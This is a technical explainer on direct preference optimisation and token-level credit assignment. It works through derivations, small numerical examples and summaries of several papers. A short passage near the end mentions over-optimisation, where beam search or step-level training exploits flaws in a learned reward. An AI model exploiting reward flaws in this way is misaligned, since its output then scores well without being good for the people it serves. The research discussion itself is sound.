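Joint normalisation would make prompts with well-rewarded responses more likely, although the policy has no influence on what users ask. Suppose half of all prompts lead to the A/B tree in which the model chooses the second token, for which $Z$ is 6.39, and the other half lead to responses with a reward of 0, for which $Z$ is 1. Joint normalisation gives the A/B prompt a probability of 86% instead of 50%. The log of the overall partition function is $\log 3.70\approx1.31$, but the average value that a policy can achieve is only half of 1.86, or 0.93. This gap is the same optimism bias as in the coin example, except that it comes from the user's choice of prompt.

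The responses to each prompt keep their correct probabilities, so the error is harmless as long as we consider one prompt at a time. It matters if we sample training examples from the joint distribution, or use the joint model to infer rewards from a log of conversations. In the second case, the fitted rewards would have to account for differences in how often users asked each question.

Joint normalisation also makes each prompt's probability depend on an additive constant in its rewards that preference comparisons leave undetermined. If we add 5 to the reward of every response to the second prompt (with $\beta=1$), no preference changes, but the joint probability of that prompt rises from 14% to 96%.

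### Random sampling is not a random transition

When the same prompt produces different responses on two runs, the randomness comes from the policy, not the environment. A transition is random only if the next prefix can vary while the current prefix and the token are held fixed. The next prefix can't vary after the model produces "Jacob", but it can after the model sends a query to a search engine, because the same query may return different pages on different days.

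The formulas add to the confusion. The soft value of a prefix is

$$V(s)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}\big]$$

which has the same form as the over-optimistic backup. But this average covers tokens, whose probabilities the policy can change, and not outcomes that the environment controls.

The two backups agree when transitions are deterministic, but they also agree when transitions are random and every possible next state has the same value. Suppose a search tool attaches a random identification number to each result, and neither the reward nor the reference model's later token probabilities depend on the number. Every possible next state then has the same value, so the optimal policy is the same under both backups. The random numbers only multiply the trajectory's probability by the chance of drawing each one.

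However, this depends on the reward function. If a flawed reward model gave even numbers higher rewards, the values would differ and the gap would return. With deterministic transitions, the backups agree for every reward function, so engineers can be sure of the result without knowing what the reward model has learned.

### The tree with a model-chosen second token

Now the model chooses the second token in the A/B tree. The response-level route multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of the reward and divides by the total, $Z=6.393$. The token-level route computes $V(B)=2.309$, then $V(x)=1.855$, and multiplies the probabilities along each branch.

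| Ending | $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r}$ | Response-level probability | Token-level probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.359 | 0.213 | 0.213 |
| B, then the good ending | 5.021 | 0.785 | 0.787 × 0.9975 = 0.785 |
| B, then the bad ending | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.787 × 0.0025 = 0.002 |

The probability of B is still 0.79, which was wrong when the environment flipped the coin. It is correct here because the model can follow B with the good ending 99.75% of the time. This raises the expected reward to 2.56, from 0.21 with the coin.

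The KL penalty is also the same whether we compute it token by token or over whole endings. The first token contributes 0.176. The second contributes 0.676 when the model chooses B, which averages to 0.532, so the total is 0.708. Comparing the model's probabilities for the three endings with their reference probabilities also gives 0.708. Expected reward minus this penalty is 1.855, which equals $\log Z$.

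In Levine's terms, the gap between the log-probability of success and its lower bound has fallen from 1.24 to zero, because the model can now produce the distribution over successful runs.

### Converting between sequence scores and token scores

Dai, Xie and Hovy (2018), in *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization*, derived the token-level recursion from a response-level target before DPO existed. They started from reward augmented maximum likelihood, a training method for tasks such as translation. Its target distribution gives each output a probability proportional to $e^{R/\tau}$, where $R$ measures how well the output matches a correct answer and $\tau$ is a temperature that plays the role of $\beta$. The method gives no target for single tokens, so Dai and colleagues set out to derive one.

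They required the token probabilities to multiply to the sequence-level target. This alone doesn't determine the Q-values, because adding a constant to all the Q-values at a prefix changes no probability. They therefore also set the Q-value of the end token equal to the immediate change in $R$. They proved that Q-values meet both requirements if and only if those Q-values satisfy the soft Bellman equation of a deterministic MDP, with string concatenation as the transition and a discount factor of 1. Their version has no reference model and rewards each token with the increase in $R$, where $R$ scores an unfinished output as if it stopped there.

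Dai and colleagues also built a training algorithm on this result. They trained a network to estimate the Q-values and gave it the correct answer as an input, which makes the future much easier to evaluate. In principle, this let them sample outputs from the target one token at a time, but the samples were too similar, so they returned to the older method's importance sampling, which reweights samples from a simpler distribution. They still reported better results than the older method on two benchmark datasets.

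Blondel and colleagues generalise the connection to a correspondence between two kinds of model. An energy-based model gives each complete sequence a score, exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum over all sequences. An autoregressive model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and normalises at every step. The response-level optimum is an energy-based model whose score is $r(x,y)/\beta+\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Blondel and colleagues therefore describe preference training by reinforcement learning as training an autoregressive model to imitate an energy-based one, which is a form of distillation. The identity at the start of the proof supports this description, since maximising the objective is the same as minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$.

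Their conversion needs only the chain rule of probability. Suppose the score of a sequence is a sum of token scores $r(s_t,y_t)$, so that its probability is $e^{r(s_1,y_1)+\dots+r(s_T,y_T)}/Z$. Summing over the last token gives the probability of the prefix before it. This replaces the factor $e^{r(s_T,y_T)}$ with $e^{V(s_T)}$, where

$$V(s_T)=\log\sum_{y}e^{r(s_T,y)}$$

Dividing the full probability by the prefix probability gives the conditional probability of the last token, $e^{r(s_T,y_T)-V(s_T)}$. Now repeat the procedure one token earlier. The score of that token has become $r(s_{T-1},y_{T-1})+V(s_T)$, because the sum over the last token left its value behind. Continuing back to the prompt gives the logits

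$$q(s,y)=r(s,y)+V(s\oplus y)$$

where $s\oplus y$ is the prefix with the token appended and the $V$ term is absent for the end token. This is the soft Bellman equation, although the derivation never mentions an agent or an objective. The inverse is $r(s,y)=q(s,y)-V(s\oplus y)$, so each set of token scores corresponds to exactly one set of logits. Blondel and colleagues call this a bijection, and they give a version with a reference model that matches the equations used here.

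Computing the score of a given sequence from logits takes one pass along the sequence, and the number of operations is proportional to the vocabulary size times the length. Computing logits from sequence scores requires a sum over every continuation, so the number of operations grows exponentially with the length.

Suppose a prompt asks for the two prime factors of a number with hundreds of digits, and the reward is high only for a correct answer. The reward is easy to compute, because a program can multiply the factors and test whether they are prime. But the optimal policy has to give high probability to the correct first digit of a factor, then to the correct second digit, and so on. A network that could do this could factor the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. The optimal token-level policy exists and is exactly the response-level optimum, but that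 doesn't make it easy to represent or find.

The correspondence does rule out the argument that next-token models can't plan because they produce one token at a time. In the optimal model, each token's logit already includes the value of everything that may follow. Blondel and colleagues prove that, when both kinds of model can represent any function, ordinary next-token training on example sequences reaches the same minimum loss as training an energy-based model on complete sequences. Bachmann and Nagarajan argued in 2024 that next-token training is inherently short-sighted. Blondel and colleagues reply that the objective has the right minimum and that planning failures come from the difficulty of reaching it.

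### Errors in the estimated future value

A real network only approximates the correct logits. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in any logit, at any prefix that continues the prompt $x$, and let $T$ be the maximum response length. Blondel and colleagues prove that the network's policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)\leq 2T\varepsilon$$

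and that the same bound holds with the two distributions exchanged. At a single prefix, errors of at most $\varepsilon$ change the average logit difference by at most $\varepsilon$ and the log of the normalising sum by at most $\varepsilon$, so the KL divergence there is at most $2\varepsilon$. The chain rule adds up at most $T$ such terms.

This bound is very loose for small errors. The KL divergence at a prefix equals half the variance of the logit error under some distribution between the two, and a quantity between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ has a variance of at most $\varepsilon^2$. The bound for the whole response therefore improves to $T\varepsilon^2/2$ whenever $\varepsilon$ is below 4. With 500 tokens and an error of 0.01, the bound falls from 10 to 0.025.

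A small $\beta$ makes the policy much more sensitive to errors in the soft Q-values, because the logits contain $Q/\beta$. At $\beta=0.05$, a Q-value error of 0.01 becomes a logit error of 0.2, and the improved bound rises from 0.025 to 10. The loss in the objective is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, so it could be as large as 0.5 in units of reward, even though no single Q-value is off by more than 0.01.

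In the A/B tree, suppose a network handles the second token perfectly but gives prefix B a value of 0, its average reward under the reference model, instead of 2.31. It then chooses B only 27% of the time, and the objective falls from 1.86 to 1.24. The network undervalues B because this average doesn't account for how well it would choose the second token, which is the opposite of the optimism bias. The KL divergence from the optimum is 0.61, below the $2T\varepsilon$ bound of 9.2.

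We can't tell from either bound how large $\varepsilon$ will be. Blondel and colleagues use an existing theorem to show that some Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, gets within any desired $\varepsilon$. But the theorem requires a network whose internal width grows with the vocabulary size, and it doesn't show that training would find the right weights. They also point out that next-token prediction is harder than scoring, because the next-token model must estimate the value of all possible continuations from the prefix alone, while a reward model can process the finished response in both directions. They leave open how much harder it is, and whether letting a model write out its reasoning first would help.

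Blondel and colleagues ran experiments in two settings small enough to enumerate every sequence and compute the losses exactly. One had 8 tokens and sequences of length 4 (4,096 sequences), and the other had 4 tokens and sequences of length 8 (65,536 sequences). The networks had either 3,633 or 76,609 parameters. In each setting, they trained an energy-based model that reads the whole sequence and a next-token model that reads only the prefix. Both models converged to the same minimum, and their loss curves stayed close throughout training. The conversion formula also matched the energy-based model's scores to the next-token model's logits.

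The logits no longer matched when the target distribution put nearly all its probability on a single sequence. The KL divergence still went to zero, but the largest logit error didn't. This is expected because the chain rule weights each prefix by how often it occurs, so a wrong logit at a prefix that almost never occurs has almost no effect on the divergence. A policy can therefore be nearly optimal and still have a large worst-case logit error.

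These experiments test learning from a known distribution over sequences, where the training signal already shows how good sequences continue. In preference training, the only signal is a reward for the responses the model samples, and it may never sample the best ones.

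## When do the response-level and token-level derivations of DPO agree?

The response-level formula from the previous section gives the optimal policy for a reward function. DPO inverts this formula to write the reward in terms of the policy, which is possible if every policy is optimal for some reward. It then puts that expression into the Bradley-Terry model and fits the policy directly to people's choices. The derivation can work with whole responses or with tokens, and both versions give the same loss for ordinary preference data.

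### The response as one action

Solved for the reward, as in the previous section, the response-level formula reads

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

On its own this isn't much use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt. If $y_w$ is the response the person preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected, then

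$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the network's policy $\pi_\theta$ and looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded choices most probable. Let $\ell_\theta(y)=\beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$ be $\beta$ times the log-ratio of a response under the network's policy. The DPO loss is then

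$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\ell_\theta(y_w)-\ell_\theta(y_l)\big)\big]$$

A training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The push is stronger when the current log-ratios rank the pair wrongly. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting. They also extend the derivation to rankings of several responses, where $Z(x)$ cancels in the same way.

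### One token at a time

The token-level derivation, from *From r to Q*, starts from two equations that hold for the optimal policy. One is $\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}=Q(s_t,y_t)-V(s_t)$, and the other is the soft Bellman equation, $Q(s_t,y_t)=r(s_t,y_t)+V(s_{t+1})$. Eliminating $Q$ gives the reward for a single token:

$$r(s_t,y_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}+V(s_t)-V(s_{t+1})$$

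When we add up the rewards along the response, the values of the later prefixes cancel as they did in the previous section, and only the value of the prompt survives:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(s_t,y_t)=V(x)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

Two responses to the same prompt share $V(x)$, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. The remaining token log-ratios sum to the log-ratio of each whole response, so the result is again the DPO loss. The same term cancels in the response-level derivation, because $V(x)=\beta\log Z(x)$.

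Switching from one derivation to the other therefore requires no code changes. However, the token-level derivation extends what the loss covers. Rafailov and colleagues use it to show that DPO can find the optimal policy however the reward is spread over the tokens, even though comparisons of whole responses don't reveal how it is spread.

### Log-ratio rewards in the tree

In the A/B tree where the model chooses the second token, the optimal policy gives B a probability of 0.787 and then the good ending 0.9975. The log-ratio rewards, with $\beta=1$, are:

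| Ending | First token | Second token | Sum | True reward | True reward minus sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −0.855 | none | −0.855 | 1 | 1.855 |
| B, then the good ending | 0.454 | 0.691 | 1.145 | 3 | 1.855 |
| B, then the bad ending | 0.454 | −5.309 | −4.855 | −3 | 1.855 |

The last column is $V(x)$. The differences in log-ratio reward between endings are right, so the rewards correctly predict that people choose the good ending over A 88% of the time and A over the bad ending 98% of the time.

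DPO doesn't need to learn the constant 1.855, which can't be determined from comparisons. Suppose the comparisons imply that the good ending's reward is 2 higher than A's and the bad ending's is 4 lower. If the log-ratio of A is $c$, the three probabilities are $\tfrac12e^{c}$, $\tfrac14e^{c+2}$ and $\tfrac14e^{c-4}$. They add up to one only if $c=-0.855$. DPO therefore reaches the optimal policy even though the comparisons don't determine whether A's reward is 1 or 101.

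### What the agreement depends on

The response-level and token-level formulas for the loss are equal for any policy whatsoever. The derivations say something stronger, namely that the policy with the lowest loss is also the optimal policy for the reward behind people's choices. For that they need several conditions:

- Both responses answer the same prompt.
- Both responses are complete.
- A response's reward is the sum of its token rewards.
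- People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, applied to the undiscounted sum.
- Appending a token has only one possible result.
- The network can represent the optimal policy.

If the prompts differ, $V(x)$ doesn't cancel. Suppose someone compares ending A with a response to a second prompt, and every response to that prompt has a reward of 0. The rewards are 1 and 0, so A should win 73% of the time. But the optimal policy for the second prompt is the reference model, so the log-ratio there is 0, while A's is −0.855. The DPO formula therefore predicts that A wins only 30% of the time. A thumbs-up on a single response has a similar problem, because there is no second $V(x)$ to cancel the first. Two continuations of the same unfinished response can be compared, since the value of their shared prefix cancels.

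Requiring the response's reward to be a sum of token rewards rules out almost no reward functions. The prefix before the end token contains the entire response, so the end token can receive any reward $r(x,y)$ while every earlier token receives zero. For example, a reward that scores a story by its worst sentence can be written this way.

The Bradley-Terry model matters mainly because it depends on reward differences. If preferences followed some other function of the difference, that function could replace $\sigma$ and $V(x)$ would still cancel. But if people prefer one response to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, no reward function fits their preferences, and neither derivation applies.

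When transitions are random, the values along the response no longer cancel, for the same reason that the response-level formula failed when the environment flipped the coin. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2025) extends the result beyond language to any decision process with a random starting state and deterministic transitions, even if the learner doesn't know the transitions in advance.

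### Unfinished responses

If the sum stops after token $k$, the value of the prefix reached at that point stays behind:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{k}r(s_t,y_t)=V(x)+\sum_{t=1}^{k}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}-V(s_{k+1})$$

In the tree, A has earned 1 so far and the fragment B has earned 0, so someone who compares only the rewards so far prefers A 73% of the time. But B has a value of 2.31, and someone who adds this future value prefers B 79% of the time. The log-ratio rewards, −0.855 for A and 0.454 for B, give the same 79% preference for B.

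In reinforcement learning, the difference $Q(s,a)-V(s)$ is the advantage of an action, and for the optimal policy it equals the log-ratio reward. Comparing total rewards is therefore equivalent to comparing summed advantages for complete responses to one prompt, but the two comparisons can rank fragments in opposite orders. Both are valid, but total reward measures what a fragment has achieved, while summed advantage measures how good a position it leaves the model in.

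Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the second comparison in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Their method, POET, cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one before training. They prove that if people compared fragments by reward so far plus future value, the optimal policy would be the same as for complete responses. Existing datasets don't contain such labels, so POET reuses the labels for complete responses.

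Cutting responses short can cause a large error in the tree. Suppose the responses in the dataset come from the reference model, so half of the B responses end well and half end badly. The good ending beats A 88% of the time and the bad ending beats it 2% of the time, which averages to 45%. If we cut every response to one token, all of these labels become comparisons between A and B, and DPO gives B a probability of 0.45 instead of 0.79. This happens because the labels reflect how the reference model continues after B, while the optimal policy would hardly ever choose the bad ending.

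To test whether real responses behave like this, Xiao and colleagues took 1,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and cut the responses at various points. Two language models then completed the fragments, and a reward model scored the results. The average score gap between preferred and rejected fragments appeared early and levelled off as the fragments grew longer. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the difference in $V$ becomes negligible. That doesn't follow if the reward comes at the end token, because neither fragment has earned any reward yet and the difference in $V$ accounts for the whole gap. The plateau does support the assumption POET needs, that a label for the complete response usually applies to the fragment too.

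They also checked this assumption directly and found that the quality ranking stayed the same after the cut in 91.4% to 98.5% of pairs, depending on the dataset. In a further experiment with three datasets, training on equal-length responses lowered a benchmark score by 2.8 points for the dataset where 93.8% of rankings stayed the same, and raised it by 2.0 and 2.9 points for those where 98.5% and 98.9% did. These results fit the derivation, but three datasets are weak evidence. Xiao and colleagues warn against using the method when the end of a response determines its quality, as the final answer often does in mathematics.

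### A network that can't represent the optimum

Xie and colleagues give an identity that shows what happens to policies other than the optimum. Let $f(s,a)$ be any estimate of the soft Q-values, $V_f$ the soft values computed from it, and $\pi_f$ the resulting policy. Then for every complete response,

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_f(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=r(x,y)-V_f(x)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[f(s_t,y_t)-r(s_t,y_t)-V_f(s_{t+1})\Big]$$

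The bracketed term is the Bellman error, the amount by which the estimate violates the soft Bellman equation at that step. At the optimum every Bellman error is zero, which leaves the equation behind DPO. Otherwise the log-ratio differs from the reward by an amount that can vary between responses, so it need not cancel when two responses are compared.

For example, suppose the network can learn the first token of the tree but must leave the second at 50-50. The KL-regularised objective is then highest when the network chooses B 27% of the time, because B followed by a random second token has a value of 0. Training with DPO on pairs drawn from the reference model instead gives 45%, as it did with the truncated responses. If the dataset compares A only with the good ending, DPO gives 88%. Maximising the correct reward gives 27% in both cases, so when the network can't reach the optimal policy,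 the DPO solution depends on which responses the dataset compares.

Large networks are far more flexible than this one, but they share parameters across prompts and can't match every probability exactly. Rafailov and colleagues also assume that the reference model gives every response a positive probability, since a response with zero reference probability has no usable log-ratio. A language model's output layer gives every token some probability, so the assumption holds, though the probability may be tiny.

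### Discounting

With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the values no longer cancel in a plain sum, as the previous section noted. The soft Bellman equation becomes $Q(s_t,y_t)=r(s_t,y_t)+\gamma V(s_{t+1})$, and the reward for a token becomes

$$r(s_t,y_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}+V(s_t)-\gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

But if we multiply the reward for token $t$ by $\gamma^{t-1}$ before adding, each intermediate value enters once with a plus and once with a minus, both times with the same weight, and the values cancel again:

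$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}r(s_t,y_t)=V(x)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) uses this result to derive D²PO, a version of DPO that multiplies each token's log-ratio by a power of $\gamma$. The derivation is exact if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model on discounted returns.

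With $\gamma=0.5$, the discounted returns in the tree are 1 for A, 1.5 for the good ending and −1.5 for the bad one. The value of the prompt falls to 1.080. The discounted sums of the log-ratio rewards are −0.080, 0.420 and −2.580, each 1.080 below the corresponding discounted return.

The response-level derivation can also handle these preferences, by treating the discounted return as the reward $r(x,y)$ of the whole response and using the ordinary DPO loss. However, it gives a different policy from the token-level derivation.

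| Ending | Response-level optimum | Discounted token-level optimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.536 | 0.461 |
| B, then the good ending | 0.442 | 0.537 |
| B, then the bad ending | 0.022 | 0.001 |

The policies differ because the discounted recursion shrinks the KL penalty on later tokens along with their rewards, while the response-level formula keeps the full penalty. But when each policy is used in its own loss, both predict the same choices, for example that people prefer the good ending to A 62% of the time. So even if we knew that people discount, we couldn't use their comparisons to decide which loss to use. The choice depends on whether we want to discount the penalty too.

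If people don't discount but the loss does, a perfectly fitted policy would be more extreme at late tokens than under ordinary DPO. At $\gamma=0.98$, the value that Shao and colleagues found best overall, token 200 has a weight of about 0.018. When two responses differ only at that token, the difference in log-ratios must be about 56 times as large as in ordinary DPO to fit the same preference. Actual training doesn't get that far, because the small weight also makes the updates to late tokens small. Xiao and colleagues describe the decay as effectively a form of truncation.

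Shao and colleagues report that, after correcting for response length, D²PO beats DPO with $\beta=0.1$ by 5.9 to 8.8 points on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the responses. Against DPO with $\beta=0.01$, also in their full results, the lead shrinks to between 2.7 and 4.8 points. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, D²PO leads by 2.1 and 1.2 points for two of the models and trails by 1.3 for the third. Much of the apparent benefit of discounting may thus come from a poor choice of $\beta$ for the baseline.

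The remaining gains also don't show that people discount later tokens. Shao and colleagues chose the decay because DPO changes early tokens most and because models are already confident about later ones. Both reasons concern models, but the derivation depends on how people judge responses.

*2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the log-ratios in each sentence by a quality score, which in effect lets $\beta$ vary within the response.

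### Length normalisation

SimPO, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the log-ratio with the average log-probability per token:

$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and neither derivation divides by it. The missing reference model is a less important difference, because a reference model that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability would add the same constant to every response's average, and that constant would cancel.

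To see why, divide the equation for the total reward by the length:

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}r(s_t,y_t)=\frac{V(x)}{|y|}+\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

The intermediate values still cancel, but the value of the prompt, $V(x)$, is now divided by each response's length, so it doesn't cancel when the lengths differ. In the tree, A has one token and the good ending has two. Their average rewards are 1 and 1.5, a difference of 0.5. Their average log-ratios are −0.855 and 0.573, a difference of 1.428. The log-ratio difference is larger by 0.928, which is half of $V(x)$. If both responses have the same length, $V(x)$ cancels and dividing by length only rescales $\beta$.

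Discounting produced the factor $\gamma^{t-1}$, but a similar change to the recursion can't produce $1/|y|$. A recursion assigns one value to each prefix, so it can use only what the prefix determines. The prefix determines a token's position but not the length of the finished response. After "Jacob", the policy has yet to choose how the response continues. The factor would have to be 1/3 if the response continues with "Zuma" and the end token, but 1/300 if the response becomes a biography 300 tokens long.

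Dividing the reward by length is compatible with both derivations. The length is known when the model produces the end token, so the reward at that token can be any function of the length. If people judge responses by their average token reward, we can define $r(x,y)$ as that average and use ordinary DPO, without dividing by length in the loss.

Xiao and colleagues note that methods such as SimPO can still yield an optimal policy for some decision process, but not for the KL-regularised one that DPO is derived from. We can infer little from this about how well these methods work. When Shao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on its own responses, SimPO scored 50.3% on AlpacaEval 2 with the length correction, against 49.9% for DPO with $\beta=0.01$. When they trained on the dataset's original responses, which other models had written, SimPO scored only 0.8%, against 40.3% for DPO with $\beta=0.1$.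 SimPO used the length factor in both runs, so that factor alone can't explain the drop.

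## What do comparisons of whole responses reveal about single tokens?

When someone rejects the answer "Jacob Zuma", we don't learn whether the problem is "Jacob", "Zuma" or ending the response there. Even unlimited comparisons of complete responses would determine each response's total reward, up to a constant for each prompt, but not how that total divides among the tokens.

### Rewards that no comparison can separate

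Comparisons determine the difference between the total rewards of any two responses to $x$, because $\sigma$ is strictly increasing. Adding a constant $c(x)$ to the total reward of every response to $x$ leaves these differences unchanged. Two token-level reward functions, $r$ and $r'$, therefore predict the same choice probabilities exactly when their totals differ by some $c(x)$.

Two such functions are related in a simple way. Let $d(s,a)=r'(s,a)-r(s,a)$, and let $\Phi(s)$ be the sum of $d$ along the path from the prompt to prefix $s$, minus $c(x)$. A prefix contains its own history, so only one path leads to it and $\Phi(s)$ has only one possible value. Appending a token adds one more term to the sum, which gives

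$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The differences add up to $c(x)$ at the end of every response, so $\Phi$ is zero there. This is potential-based shaping, and $\Phi$ is the potential. Rafailov and colleagues use this shaping to define when two token-level rewards are equivalent.

A 1999 theorem of Ng and colleagues implies that $r$ and $r'$ have the same optimal policy. This remains true with a KL penalty, because over a complete response the potentials cancel except for $-\Phi(x)$, which the policy can't influence.

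The potential can take any value at each unfinished prefix, including the prompt. The A/B tree has four token rewards and three endings. Comparisons determine two differences in total reward between the endings, which leaves two free numbers, one for the prompt and one for prefix B. A response of 300 tokens has 300 unfinished prefixes, including the prompt, and so 300 free numbers.

Here are three reward functions for the tree in which the model chooses the second token:

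| Token | Reward only at the end | Log-ratio reward | Early penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | −0.855 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.454 | −10 |
| Good ending after B | 3 | 0.691 | 13 |
| Bad ending after B | −3 | −5.309 | 7 |

All three functions predict the same choices between endings and have the same optimal policy, which chooses B with probability 0.79, even though B looks neutral in the first column, good in the second and terrible in the third.

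### The advantage

Comparisons can determine a token's advantage, $Q(s,a)-V(s)$, but not its reward. Shaping lowers both $Q(s,a)$ and $V(s)$ by $\Phi(s)$, so their difference stays the same. For a fixed $\beta$ and reference model, every reward function that fits the comparisons gives the same advantages.

Choosing $\Phi=V$ gives the log-ratio reward of the optimal policy, which equals this advantage. The soft value of every prefix is then zero. Each token receives the whole change in the response's prospects as soon as it appears, so B gets its 0.454 before the good ending has appeared.

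This credit depends on both $\beta$ and the rewards. At $\beta=10$, the policy must stay close to the reference model, so it can make the bad ending only slightly less likely. The advantage of B is then −0.28, even though the rewards for the endings are still 1, 3 and −3.

A negative log-ratio also doesn't mean a token is wrong. Rafailov and colleagues point out that, at each prefix, the average log-ratio reward over the reference model's own tokens is $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which is never positive. An ordinary token from the reference model will therefore often have a negative log-ratio.

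All of this assumes enough comparisons to determine every difference, but a typical dataset has only one pair or a few for each prompt. Suppose the data for the tree compare only the good ending with A, and people choose the good ending 88% of the time. DPO then fits perfectly whenever the two log-ratio totals differ by 2. Many policies meet this condition:

| Probability of the good ending after B | Log-ratio reward of B | Log-ratio reward of the good ending's token |
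| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| 0.50 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 0.9975 | 0.45 | 0.69 |

The loss is the same for all three, so the token scores depend on how the network generalises from other prompts. Xiao and colleagues similarly note that training can give a preferred response a much higher total than the rejected one without separating their opening tokens. Whether DPO gives credit to the right tokens therefore has to be tested by experiment.

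### Planted errors and beam search

Rafailov and colleagues offered the first evidence in 2024. They used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and introduced two errors, raising the offered salary from 38k to 250k and changing an entry-level position to a management position. The log-ratio rewards changed mostly at the erroneous words. This was true of the second error even with the first already in the model's context.

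They describe this as a qualitative result and call for larger studies. A few examples can show that credit assignment sometimes works, but not how often it fails. In a later, less favorable example from *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), which proposes a competing method, DPO gave nearly uniform rewards across a pair of responses. It marked down several wrong tokens, such as an incorrect "13", but missed subtler differences between the responses.

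*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) reports that log-probability changes concentrate on the relevant tokens when a prompt gives Llama 3.1 8B information about a user. These changes come from the prompt, not from preference training, so the result provides little evidence about what DPO learns from comparisons.

Rafailov and colleagues also tested whether the token scores help in a search. Beam search builds several partial responses in parallel and keeps the most probable ones after each token. The equation for unfinished responses in the previous section shows that, under the optimal policy and up to the constant $V(x)$, $\beta$ times the log-probability of a partial response is the reward so far, plus $\beta$ times its log-probability under the reference model, plus the value of what may follow. Searching for the most probable continuation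 therefore maximises this sum without a separate value model.

On 256 held-out prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, five beams raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10–15% over a single beam. With more than five beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this as over-optimisation, in which the search finds text that the learned reward scores too highly. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) mentions a related problem in reinforcement learning, where researchers generally expect a model trained only on step-level rewards to exploit their flaws.

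The gain from searching with five beams fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because beam search also helps translation systems that have had no preference training. The gain might not come from anything DPO taught the model about individual tokens.

Zhang and colleagues use the shaping argument to search for responses that suit a particular user. They score each token with a weighted combination of two log-probabilities, one with the user's stated preference in the prompt and one without. This score differs from their intended reward only by a potential that they can't compute. For complete responses to the same prompt, the potential only adds a constant, so it doesn't affect the ranking. For fragments, the potential at the last token remains in the score. This helps the search because the potential is built from soft values, which give a rough estimate of what the fragment may lead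 to.

### Ranking solutions and finding errors

Mathematics offers a stricter test, because a solution has steps that people or programs can check. A process reward model scores each step, while an outcome reward model scores only the finished solution. Step labels are expensive. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, proposed training an outcome reward model whose reward is a log-ratio, $r_\theta(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, and then using the same log-ratio on unfinished solutions. They justify this with an identity:

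$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid s_i)}=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{\leq t})}\big[e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

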